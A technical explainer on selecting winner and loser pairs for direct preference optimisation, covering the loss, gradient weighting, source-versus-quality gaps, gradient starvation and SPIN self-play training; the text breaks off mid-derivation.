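# Choosing Preference Pairs for Preference Optimisation: Ground-Truth Winners, Self-Generated Losers and Ranked Samples

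## Preference pairs and the training that uses them

Preference optimisation trains a generative model on comparisons. Each example has a prompt and two outputs, one better and one worse, and training raises the model's probability of producing the better output relative to the worse one. Developers apply it to chatbots, speech synthesisers and image generators, usually after the model has learned to imitate good examples. The best-known algorithm is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). DPO does not specify how to choose the pairs, and the obvious choice, a human-made output as the better one and the model's own as the worse, sometimes gives poor results.

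### The probability of an output

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole output is the product of these step-by-step probabilities:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$$

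Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is an output of $m$ tokens, $y_{<j}$ is the sequence of tokens before the $j$-th, and $\theta$ is the set of model parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. An output of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has probability 0.09. Over hundreds of tokens the product becomes extremely small, so in practice people use its natural logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. A log-probability of −40 is a chance of about four in a billion billion. If two log-probabilities differ by 1, one output is about 2.7 times as probable as the other.

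The same formula applies to speech once an audio codec has turned the waveform into tokens. *Preference Alignment Improves Language Model-Based TTS* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trains a text-to-speech model that represents each second of speech as 50 frames of eight codes, or 400 tokens. The model's prompt is a text plus a three-second clip of the voice to imitate. Diffusion and flow models, which generate an image or a sound by removing noise in steps, have no such product over tokens, so DPO needs an adapted loss for them.

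### Why imitation is not the last stage

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate. It raises the probability of given outputs by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training data. The outputs are normally the ground truth, meaning whatever came with the data: a human recording, a reference translation, a written answer. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, show that minimising this loss is the same as minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the data's distribution and the model's. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, so a perfect SFT run would end with a model that generates outputs exactly as often as the data's authors would have written them.

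Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to maximise the likelihood of human demonstrations, a target with known faults. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that likelihood does not distinguish grave errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as choosing the wrong synonym. SFT also pushes the model to put probability on every demonstration, including poor ones. When the model later generates text, it continues from its own earlier tokens instead of a human author's, which can degrade the result.

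A comparison shows which of two outputs is worse, which a single demonstration cannot do. Comparisons are also often easier to collect, since, as Rafailov and colleagues note, people can often judge two answers more easily than they can write an expert one. Training on comparisons can also make a model better than its demonstrations. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, labellers preferred summaries from models trained this way over the human-written references in the dataset. The ground truth is therefore not necessarily the best output available for a prompt, which is important when deciding whether to use it as the winner in a pair.

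### From a comparison to a loss

A preference pair consists of two outputs for the same prompt, one labelled the winner, $y_w$, and the other the loser, $y_l$. Training software tends to call them "chosen" and "rejected". In a minimal example from the documentation for Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, a widely used implementation, the prompt is "The sky is", the chosen completion is "blue" and the rejected completion is "green".

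To learn from such labels one needs an account of how they arise. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each output has a hidden score, or reward, $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one output beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

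The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If one response's reward is higher by 1, its chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, its chance is 95%.

Before DPO, developers used these comparisons in a two-step method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. They first fitted a separate reward model to the labels. Then they used reinforcement learning to train the generative model to maximise the reward minus a penalty. The penalty is $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the model being trained and the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model, which is usually the product of SFT. A larger $\beta$ keeps the trained model closer to the reference model.

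DPO collapses the two steps into one. For any reward function, the model $\pi^*$ that best solves the penalised problem has a known form: it multiplies the reference model's probability of each output by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

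where $Z(x)$ is the rescaling constant. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because it is a sum over every possible output. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss on the generative model itself. For a single pair it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_w}{q_w} - \beta \log \frac{p_l}{q_l}\right)$$

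where $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the probabilities that the model in training gives to the winner and the loser, and $q_w$ and $q_l$ are the reference model's probabilities for the same two outputs. Training minimises the average of this loss over all pairs. Each of the two terms inside the brackets is the implicit reward of one output: $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between the trained model's probability and the reference model's. The winner's implicit reward minus the loser's is the implicit margin.

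A made-up pair shows the arithmetic, with $\beta = 0.1$.

| | Winner | Loser |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference model | −60 | −50 |
| Log-probability under the trained model | −58 | −54 |
| Change | +2 | −4 |
| Implicit reward (change × 0.1) | +0.2 | −0.4 |

The implicit margin is 0.2 − (−0.4) = 0.6. Since σ(0.6) is about 0.646, the loss is −log 0.646, or about 0.44. Before the first update, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so every margin is 0 and every pair has a loss of log 2, about 0.69. Training has therefore lowered the loss on this pair.

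The loss does not require the winner to become more probable. If the winner had fallen to −63 and the loser to −59, the changes would be −3 and −9, so the margin would again be 0.6 and the loss would be the same. The lost probability would go to outputs other than the winner and loser. According to Hugging Face, training typically widens the margin more by suppressing losers than by raising winners.

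The choice of $\beta$ also has a large effect on the loss. With $\beta = 1$, the changes in the table would give a margin of 6 and a loss of 0.002, so the pair would have little further effect on training. With $\beta = 0.01$, the margin would be 0.06 and the loss 0.66, only slightly below its starting value. Tian and colleagues tried all three settings.

### Two meanings of "win rate"

The literature uses the phrase "win rate" for two quantities that have little to do with each other.

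The training win rate is the share of training pairs whose implicit margin is positive. Tian and colleagues use "win rate" in this sense. It is also called reward accuracy, and the Hugging Face trainer logs it as "rewards/accuracies". *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes it from ranking accuracy, which measures whether the trained model assigns the winner a higher probability than the loser, without using a reference model. The pair in the table counts as correct for reward accuracy because its margin is positive, but not for ranking accuracy, because the trained model still assigns the loser about 55 times the probability of the winner.

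The judged win rate is the share of comparisons in which people or a judge model prefer the trained model's output to another system's. Rafailov and colleagues measure win rates by having GPT-4 compare new outputs from their model with reference summaries or with the preferred answers in a test set.

A training win rate is measured on outputs fixed in advance, while a judged win rate is measured on what the model generates now. A model can rank every training pair correctly and still write no better, especially if it would rarely produce either output in the pair. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) raises this objection to accuracy on fixed pairs in general, and cites evidence that such accuracies correlate only weakly with judged win rates.

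### Filling the two slots

The DPO loss is indifferent to where the two outputs came from. In practice there are four common ways to fill the slots.

The method that takes the least work pairs ground truth with a self-generated sample, an output drawn from the model in training or from the checkpoint it started from. Nobody has to compare the two outputs, because the label rests on the assumption that ground truth is always better. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPIN, which uses this pairing. The answer in the SFT dataset is the winner and the model's own answer to the same prompt is the loser, and after each round the newly trained model generates new losers. One prompt is about how commuters in Southampton mostly travel. The ground truth opens with a disclaimer about current data and then names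 buses, while the model's sample states that 55% of commuters drive. *SpeechAlign* (Zhang et al., 2024) applies the pairing to speech, with "golden" codec tokens as winners and synthetic ones as losers, also over repeated rounds.

A second approach draws several samples from the model for one prompt, scores them, and takes the winner from the top and the loser from the bottom. Tian and colleagues generated ten utterances per prompt, scored them with an automatic metric such as speaker similarity, and drew winners from the best 20% and losers from the worst 20%. The standard recipe of Rafailov and colleagues is similar, but uses two samples from the reference model and a human label instead of a metric. Recent speech systems use more elaborate scoring. *Voxtral TTS* (2026) combines word error rate, speaker similarity, loudness consistency, predicted listener ratings and judgements from language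 models. *AlignDPO* (2026) first separates candidates with hallucinated speech from clean ones, then ranks within each set.

Developers with access to a stronger model can use its output as the winner and their own model's sample as the loser. As with ground truth, the label depends only on the source of the response. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *More is Less*, taking winners from GPT-4o and from larger open models. They also describe a public dataset from Intel that applies the same rule to two outside models, with GPT-4's answer always the winner and LLaMA-13B's always the loser.

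Finally, both outputs can come from other models, as happens when someone trains on a public preference dataset. UltraFeedback uses outputs from four of 17 models for each prompt, and Chatbot Arena draws on a pool of 20. Such data are free to reuse, but they may be quite unlike what the model in training would generate. Rafailov and colleagues therefore recommend running SFT on the winners first, to bring the reference model closer to the data.

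These choices differ in how closely the pair matches the model's own behaviour. An output is on-policy if the current version of the model generated it, and off-policy otherwise. A sample from the starting checkpoint is self-generated, but it becomes off-policy once training changes the model.

Preference pairs also differ in two kinds of distance between winner and loser. The quality gap is the difference between the scores that a metric, a reward model or a rater gives them. The distribution gap is how easily one can tell their sources apart by any feature, relevant or not. For example, suppose every human recording in a dataset had a faint hiss and no synthetic sample did. A recording and a sample could be equally clear and pleasant, and so have a quality gap of zero, but one could still identify the winner every time by the hiss.

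### The trouble with the safest winner

Ground truth seems the safest choice of winner. It comes with the data, it doesn't depend on a metric that might be wrong, and for speech it is a recording of a real person. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue on theoretical grounds that DPO's performance depends mostly on the quality of the winners and much less on the quality of the losers, which supports using ground truth when it is the best output available. SPIN and SpeechAlign both improved their models with ground-truth winners.

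Yet when Tian and colleagues compared the two approaches on one speech model, pairing ground truth with a random sample did worse than pairing ranked samples on all three of their metrics, even though its training win rate had reached 99.9% after only 20 updates. Wang and colleagues found something similar in safety training. Models were easier to jailbreak when the winners came from GPT-4o or from the dataset's human-preferred responses than when the pairs came from the models' own ranked samples. The choice made almost no difference on general benchmarks. Both groups suspect that the distribution gap is the cause, because if the source of an output is obvious, a model can drive the loss to nearly zero by learning to recognise the source without learning to judge quality.

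## What determines how much the model learns from one pair

DPO updates the model using the gradient of the loss on a pair. The gradient is a vector with one entry per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. A training step moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction, so how much the model can learn from a pair depends on the gradient's length and direction.

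### The gradient and its weight

Write $m$ for the implicit margin of a pair, so that the DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$. Its derivative with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. The reference model never changes, so its probabilities contribute nothing to the gradient, and the gradient of $m$ is $\beta$ times the difference between the gradients of $\log p_w$ and $\log p_l$, the trained model's log-probabilities for the winner and the loser. Multiplying the two pieces gives the formula in Rafailov and colleagues:

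$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log p_w - \nabla_\theta \log p_l\big)$$

The bracket sets the direction of the update, which makes the winner more probable and the loser less probable. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is the weight, a number between 0 and 1. It equals the probability, under the Bradley–Terry model with the implicit rewards, that the loser beats the winner. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this factor, so that every pair had full weight, the language model could degenerate.

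| Implicit margin | Weight | Share of the starting weight | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 100% | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 24% | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 1.3% | 0.0067 |
| 7 | 0.00091 | 0.18% | 0.00091 |

If the bracketed term in the gradient is the same, moving the model as far as one update at margin 0 takes about 75 updates at margin 5 and about 550 at margin 7.

The weight keeps rising as the margin falls below zero, reaching 0.88 at a margin of −2, so the pairs that the model ranks most wrongly get the most weight. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, argue that pairs with small margins give the largest gradients. Their argument covers only the weight, and holds there as long as no margin is negative, a restriction they state. A pair with a weight of one half can still produce almost no update if its bracket is close to zero.

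The $\beta$ in front of the formula also scales the gradient. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, measured the first gradient in runs on a four-billion-parameter Qwen model and found it proportional to $\beta$, to within about 2%, over a twentyfold range. So $\beta$ acts partly as a learning rate, at least under plain gradient descent. Adaptive optimisers such as AdamW, which rescale each parameter's step, hide some of this effect. A larger $\beta$ also turns the same change in log-probabilities into a larger margin, which makes the weight fall sooner. *ξ-DPO* (2026) derives the same pattern for a related loss that divides log-probabilities by length. In that loss, raising $\beta$ sharpens the decay for pairs with large positive gaps and strengthens the updates for pairs in the wrong order.

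Kruzhilov also estimates when a pair stops mattering. Suppose an update becomes negligible once $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ drops below some tolerance $\tau$, which lumps together noise, the decay of the learning rate and the finite length of training. Solving for the margin gives

$$m^* = \log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right)$$

provided that $\beta$ is more than twice $\tau$. If it is less, training never gets going. Kruzhilov's runs fit a $\tau$ of about 0.0006, which puts the stopping point near a margin of 5 for $\beta = 0.1$ and near 2.7 for $\beta = 0.01$. Another optimiser or learning rate would give another $\tau$, so these figures are only a rough guide.

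### Equal starts, unequal speeds

Every margin starts at 0, so every pair starts with a weight of one half, however obvious the difference between winner and loser. A wide gap shrinks the signal only by making the margin grow faster during training.

To see what sets that speed, write $g$ for the bracket, the difference between the two log-probability gradients. A small step of size $\eta$ on one pair changes that pair's margin by approximately

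$$\Delta m \approx \eta\,\beta^2\,\sigma(-m)\,\lVert g \rVert^2$$

A pair's margin initially grows in proportion to the square of the length of $g$. If one pair's $g$ is ten times as long as another's, its margin starts out growing a hundred times as fast.

Training on one pair also changes the margins of other pairs. A step on pair $i$ changes the margin of pair $j$ by about $\eta\,\beta^2\,\sigma(-m_i)\; g_i \cdot g_j$, where the dot product is large when the two vectors point the same way. If every winner in a dataset is a human recording and every loser is synthetic, all the vectors $g$ share a component along whatever separates recordings from synthetic speech. Each update then raises the margin on the whole dataset, including pairs the model has not trained on yet. This would explain how Tian and colleagues' speech model could reach a training win rate of 99.9% after 20 updates. Differences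 in quality tend to be more specific to each pair. If one sample garbles a surname and another drops a word, an update on the first pair raises the second pair's margin less.

### Three ways to lose the signal

A model can learn too little from a pair for three reasons, which are easy to confuse because the usual remedy for one can make another worse.

The weight on a pair can fall close to zero if the margin grows quickly on one easy difference. The pair's other differences, such as a better rhythm or a correct fact, still contribute to the bracketed term, but that term is then multiplied by 0.01 or less, so the model learns little from them.

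Even when a pair has a large weight and produces a large update, the gradient can encode the source of the outputs instead of their quality. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes close to isolating this effect. The researchers trained models to write code, using verified GPT-4o solutions as the winners and changing only the losers. When the losers were gibberish of the same length as real answers, DPO gave little improvement over further training on the winners alone. Gibberish is very easy to tell apart from code, but the difference has almost nothing to do with writing better code. Losers taken from other prompts worked better than gibberish, even with their code tokens shuffled, apparently because they still contained material relevant to the task.

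Finally, the model learns little from a pair if the winner and loser are too alike. When the two outputs share most of their features, $\nabla \log p_w$ and $\nabla \log p_l$ point in almost the same direction and mostly cancel when subtracted. In an example from Cai and colleagues, the task is to return the largest number in a list, `max(xs)`. The wrong answer `min(xs)` contrasts clearly with this because it picks the minimum. The wrong answer `max(0, max(xs))` offers much less contrast because it also picks the maximum and is wrong only when every number is negative. They suspect that a capable model's own failures make poor losers because of near misses like this. A 14-billion-parameter model's score on held-out coding problems rose from 59.7% to 63.3% when the losers came from a one-billion-parameter Llama model instead of the larger model's own original version.

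*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) uses the same vectors to describe when trouble arises, which is when the inner product of the winner's and loser's gradients is large relative to the gradients' norms. The margin can then grow while the loser becomes more probable, because the winner gains even more. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) links a similar measure, computed from the model's internal representations of the two outputs, to winners becoming less probable during training.

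A bigger difference between winner and loser can help by preventing cancellation, but it can also hurt by making the weight collapse faster. Which effect matters more depends on how much of the difference is in quality.

### A two-feature example

A toy model with two parameters shows how a difference in source can crowd out a difference in quality. Let the margin be

$$m = w_s x_s + w_q x_q$$

where $x_s$ is how much winner and loser differ in features that reveal their source, $x_q$ is how much they differ in quality, and $w_s$ and $w_q$ are what the model learns about each. Both weights start at zero. Each step adds $0.1 \times \sigma(-m) \times x_s$ to $w_s$ and $0.1 \times \sigma(-m) \times x_q$ to $w_q$, which is gradient descent on $-\log\sigma(m)$ with a step size of 0.1.

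In this example, a ground-truth winner paired with a self-generated loser has $x_s = 10$ and $x_q = 1$, while two ranked samples from the same model have $x_s = 0$ and $x_q = 1$. The difference in quality is the same for both pairs.

On the first step, the weight is 0.5 for both kinds of pair, so $w_q$ rises to 0.05 in both. The ground-truth pair also raises $w_s$ to 0.5, so its margin is now $0.5 \times 10 + 0.05 \times 1 = 5.05$, while the ranked pair's margin is 0.05. On the second step, the ground-truth pair has a weight of $\sigma(-5.05) = 0.0064$, so it adds 0.0006 to $w_q$. The ranked pair has a weight of 0.488, so it adds 0.049.

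| Steps taken | Ground truth: margin | Ground truth: next weight | Ground truth: $w_q$ | Ranked: margin | Ranked: next weight | Ranked: $w_q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 5.05 | 0.0064 | 0.050 | 0.05 | 0.488 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 5.11 | 0.0060 | 0.051 | 0.10 | 0.475 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 5.29 | 0.0050 | 0.052 | 0.24 | 0.441 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 5.52 | 0.0040 | 0.055 | 0.45 | 0.390 | 0.45 |
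| 20 | 5.86 | 0.0028 | 0.058 | 0.80 | 0.310 | 0.80 |

After 20 steps, the model has learned about 14 times as much about quality from the ranked pairs as from the ground-truth pairs. Nearly all of what it learned from the ground-truth pairs came in the first step. Yet the ground-truth run has a much lower loss, 0.003 against 0.37, so anyone looking only at the loss would prefer it.

A smaller step size wouldn't help, because every update in the ground-truth run goes in the direction (10, 1) and $w_q$ is therefore always the margin divided by 101. For $w_q$ to reach 0.8, the margin would have to be about 81. Updates near that margin have such small weights that reaching it would take around $10^{34}$ steps.

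All the pairs in the toy example are identical, whereas in a real dataset some ground-truth outputs resemble the model's own more than others do, and those pairs keep their weight for longer. The example's features are fixed, while a neural network's features change as it trains. The example also uses plain gradient descent. Adam would move $w_s$ and $w_q$ at the same speed, making $w_q$'s share of the margin 1/11 instead of 1/101. Real features are spread over many parameters, though, so Adam cannot separate them as neatly. Setting $x_s = 10$ is arbitrary, and so is giving $x_q$ the same value in both cases. A human recording may well beat a synthetic sample by more than one synthetic sample beats another. With $x_q = 5$ for the ground-truth pairs, $w_q$ would reach about 0.25 in the first step and then stall in the same way. Most importantly, the example assumes that nothing learned about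 the source is useful, though some of it may be.

### What the loss is aiming at

The gradient describes one step. The minimum of the loss describes where the steps would lead if training had unlimited data and time.

Take two possible outputs $a$ and $b$ for one prompt. Suppose that winners come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and losers, independently, from a distribution $\pi_l$. A pair with $a$ as winner and $b$ as loser has probability $\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)$, and the reverse pair has probability $\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)$. The logarithm of the odds between them is

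$$\log\frac{\pi_w(a)}{\pi_l(a)} - \log\frac{\pi_w(b)}{\pi_l(b)}$$

A logistic loss is lowest when the margin equals these log-odds. The margin of $a$ over $b$ is $\beta \log \pi(a)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)$ minus the same term for $b$. Setting the two expressions equal for every $a$ and $b$ gives

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

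Pan and colleagues prove this differently in their Theorem 4.3. The result holds even if no one's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, but it assumes that winners and losers are independent given the prompt. Ranked samples break that assumption because whoever builds the pair picks both from one batch by comparing them.

According to the theorem, DPO learns the reward $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$, up to a constant. The ratio is how much more often an output appears among the winners than among the losers. If the same model generates both and a metric sorts them, the ratio reflects the metric. If the winners are ground truth and the losers are self-generated, the ratio measures how human-made the output looks, and it reflects quality only to the extent that looking human-made correlates with quality.

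A hypothetical example shows the effect of overlap between winners and losers. Suppose the only possible outputs are A and B. Winners are A 60% of the time and B 40%, while losers are A 40% of the time and B 60%. Then A beats B in 36% of pairs, B beats A in 16%, and the rest are ties between identical outputs. The best margin for A over B is log(36/16), or 0.81. The pairs in which B wins stop the margin from growing beyond that, so a pair with A as winner keeps a weight of 0.31 indefinitely.

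If the distributions barely overlap, so that winners are A 99.9% of the time and losers are B 99.9% of the time, the best margin is 13.8. B beats A in one pair per million, so a dataset of 10,000 pairs will almost certainly contain no such pair. Without one to limit it, the margin grows slowly until the weight is too small to matter.

If the ground-truth and self-generated outputs do not overlap at all, the ratio is infinite for every ground-truth output and zero for every self-generated one, whatever its quality, so the formula no longer ranks outputs within either group. But after training, the model will mostly generate outputs much like its old ones, and its developers want it to prefer the good ones among them. The loss does not directly train it to do this, though a neural network may still generalise usefully from one group to the other.

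When $\beta$ is below 1, the exponent $1/\beta$ exaggerates the difference between the winners' and losers' distributions. If losers come from the reference model and $\beta = 1$, the formula reduces to $\pi_w$, as Pan and colleagues note, so a perfect run would reproduce the ground truth. At $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is 10. In the overlapping example, if the losers' distribution is also the reference, the best model would then produce A 99.95% of the time, although the ground truth is A only 60% of the time.

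Real runs stop long before this minimum, so the early updates may matter more than the minimum itself. With ground-truth winners and self-generated losers, the first update is on average $\beta/2$ times the SFT gradient on the ground truth. This is because every weight starts at one half, and the average of $\nabla \log \pi(y)$ over a model's own samples is zero, since its probabilities must sum to one. The losers' contribution therefore averages out. Pan and colleagues extend this to a whole run in their Theorem 4.5, which shows that DPO approximates SFT with a penalty for leaving the reference model if $\beta$ is small and the model keeps generating fresh losers. In their experiments, the two methods scored similarly on five benchmarks.

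Ranked samples behave differently from the first training step onwards. The metric decides which sample wins and which loses, so the winner and loser terms do not average out separately, and the update pushes the model towards outputs that score better than its typical ones. This can improve on what the model already does well in ways that imitating the ground truth may miss, but the update is only as good as the metric.

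### Saturated discriminators

Researchers met versions of this problem well before DPO. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator makes samples, such as images, and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. The generator improves by following the discriminator's gradient. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), which introduced the method, describes how the discriminator rejects a poor generator's samples with high confidence, causing the generator's loss to saturate, or go flat. A plot in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) shows very little gradient for any sample that is probably fake.

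Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, proved that this difficulty extends beyond early training. If real and generated images occupy separate regions, or thin surfaces that hardly intersect, a perfect discriminator exists, and its output is constant around almost every sample. As the trained discriminator approaches this perfect one, the generator's gradient shrinks to zero. They also trained a generator for 1, 10 and 25 epochs, froze it each time, and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The discriminator reached 100% accuracy, sometimes in fewer than 50 iterations, even against the 25-epoch generator, whose samples looked remarkably good. Because of this distribution gap, a network can easily identify generated images even when they look convincing to people.

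DPO differs from a GAN in how the gradient reaches the model. A GAN's generator learns through a separate discriminator, which can become perfect before the generator has changed at all. In DPO the model is its own discriminator. A margin can grow only if the model changes its probabilities, so by the time the weight has collapsed the model has learned something, even if only about the source of the responses. The GAN remedy doesn't transfer easily to DPO. The 2014 paper replaces the generator's loss with one that has strong gradients when the discriminator easily rejects the generator's samples. The nearest equivalent in DPO would be to keep the weight high on pairs that the model already ranks correctly, but Rafailov and colleagues got degenerate models when they removed the weight altogether.

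### Ratios between distant distributions

Pan and colleagues' theorem shows that DPO is a case of density-ratio estimation, an established technique in statistics. To estimate the ratio between two distributions, one trains a classifier to tell their samples apart and calculates the ratio from its output. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, found that when the distributions are far apart, the classifier becomes almost perfectly accurate but its estimate of the ratio stays poor. They call this the density-chasm problem, and in their experiments it appeared once the KL divergence exceeded about 20 nats (natural-log units).

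They showed that a shortage of samples is enough to cause it. In one test, they used a classifier with a single parameter and the correct form, and fitted it by grid search to remove any difficulty with optimisation. With 10,000 samples from a very narrow and a very broad bell curve, the estimate was still far off. Over the range they tested, the error fell only linearly as the number of samples grew exponentially. This happens because, as in the two-output example, the cases that would determine the ratio are too rare to appear in the data.

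Twenty nats is a small difference for a long output. For one second of speech encoded as 400 tokens, it averages 0.05 nats per token. Ground-truth recordings and a model's samples could easily differ by more than 20 nats over a full sentence, although the threshold probably won't be exactly the same as in the settings that Rhodes and colleagues studied.

To fix this, they build intermediate datasets that lead gradually from one distribution to the other, estimate the ratio between each neighbouring pair, and multiply the results. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) describes another remedy, which normalises the length of each step and replaces the logistic loss with an exponential one. This could stop the updates from shrinking, but in the two-feature example it would still change the source weight ten times as much as the quality weight.

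The comparison is limited because Rhodes and colleagues aim for an accurate ratio, while preference optimisation uses the ratio to get a better generator. A perfect estimate of the ratio between human recordings and synthetic ones would be a perfect detector of synthetic speech. It would rank the model's own samples by how human they seem, which is useful if the ranking reflects what listeners care about and less useful if it depends mostly on background hiss.

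### Gradient starvation

The closest parallel to the two-feature example comes from ordinary classifiers. In *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) trained a network to tell dogs from cats using photographs in which they had brightened every dog and darkened every cat. The network classified 100% of the altered test images correctly but only 43.2% of the unaltered ones, which is worse than guessing. Whiskers and ears were still visible in the training images, but brightness alone had already brought the loss close to zero, leaving too little gradient to learn the other features. Tachet des Combes and colleagues named this effect gradient starvation.

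They also worked out a simple case in which one feature appears in every example of a class and a second, equally reliable feature appears in only 10% of them. By the time the network is 99.99% confident about examples with the common feature, its confidence in an example that has only the rare feature is at most 72%.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) formally defines the idea. One feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the network's final response to the second. The paper proves that this happens with the same kind of logistic loss that DPO uses, for a network so wide that it behaves almost linearly, with two classes and two features whose learning is coupled. Experiments on ordinary networks suggest that the effect also occurs without these simplifications. In a thought experiment the paper discusses, a chess book marks the best move in every position with a red arrow. A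 network can reach zero loss by learning chess or by learning to follow the arrows. It typically learns to follow the arrows, and the loss then provides no gradient for learning chess.

A codec artefact, a turn of phrase or a typical length can give away a ground-truth winner, much as a red arrow can give away the class of a training example. A classifier that relies on the arrows fails when they disappear at test time. A generator isn't tested this way, but learning the source's features changes its outputs, sometimes for the better. If human recordings differ from synthetic ones mainly in having natural rhythm, a model that learns only to imitate the source will sound more natural. *Gradient Starvation* similarly notes that starvation protects a classifier from overfitting when the dominant feature is also the one that matters on new data. The harm to a generator therefore depends on whether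 people would want the model to copy the features that give the ground truth away.

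## Ground truth as winner and the model's own sample as loser

A dataset for supervised fine-tuning already pairs each prompt with a good output, which can serve as the winner, and the model can generate the loser with little compute. These losers also contain the model's current mistakes, whereas the bad answers in a public dataset may contain mistakes it never makes. Chen and colleagues based SPIN (self-play fine-tuning) on this idea, and other groups have applied it to speech and images.

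### One round of SPIN

Chen and colleagues describe SPIN as a game between two copies of one language model. The "main player" learns to distinguish ground-truth responses from the opponent's, and the "opponent" learns to write responses that the main player cannot distinguish. A round has four steps:

1. The latest checkpoint writes a response to every prompt in the dataset.
2. Each of these responses becomes the loser in a pair whose winner is the ground-truth response to the same prompt.
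3. A copy of the checkpoint trains on the pairs with the DPO loss, while the checkpoint itself serves as the reference model.
4. The trained copy replaces the checkpoint, both as opponent and as reference model, and the next round begins.

Ordinary DPO keeps one reference model throughout, but SPIN replaces it every round, which resets every implicit margin to zero and every pair's weight to its starting value of one half. A ground-truth response can therefore contribute to the next round even if its pair had lost its weight by the end of the last one.

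One training run updates both players. The main player is in effect a function $f$ that scores responses, and training widens the gap between its scores for the ground truth and for the opponent's responses. The best opponent maximises that score minus a KL penalty for moving away from the last checkpoint, $\pi_t$. As in the derivation of DPO, the solution is the checkpoint's probabilities multiplied by $e^{f/\beta}$. Chen and colleagues restrict $f$ to the form $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_t)$. Substituting this into the solution gives $\pi_\theta$, so the model trained as the main player is also the best opponent for the next round.

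The simplest loss for the main player would be linear, rewarding any increase in the score gap equally. But a linear loss has no lower bound, so continued training could drive the score of the model's own responses to minus infinity. Chen and colleagues chose the logistic loss because it is smooth, never negative and flattens out exponentially as the gap grows, which keeps the scores from growing too large. This flattening also makes the weight on easy pairs fall towards zero. A linear loss would avoid that by giving every pair full weight throughout training, but Rafailov and colleagues saw models degenerate under such constant weighting.

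### Why the rounds come to a stop

Chen and colleagues prove that a checkpoint minimises the SPIN loss if its distribution matches the data distribution, and that if the two differ, there is a choice of $\beta$ for which it does not.

If the distributions match, any two responses $a$ and $b$ are equally likely to be paired with either one as the winner. If the model gives $a$ a margin of $m$ over $b$, its average loss over the two orderings is $\tfrac{1}{2}[\ell(m) + \ell(-m)]$, where $\ell$ is the loss function. For a convex $\ell$, this is never less than $\ell(0)$. With the logistic loss, a margin of 0 gives a loss of 0.69, while a margin of 1 gives 0.31 on one ordering and 1.31 on the other, or 0.81 on average. Any change therefore raises the average loss, so training leaves the model as it is.

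Now suppose that the distributions differ. Chen and colleagues compare the checkpoint with a model that reproduces the data exactly. As $\beta$ rises from zero, the second model's loss starts to fall below the checkpoint's at a rate of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{data}} \,\|\, \pi_t) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_t \,\|\, \pi_{\text{data}})\big]$$

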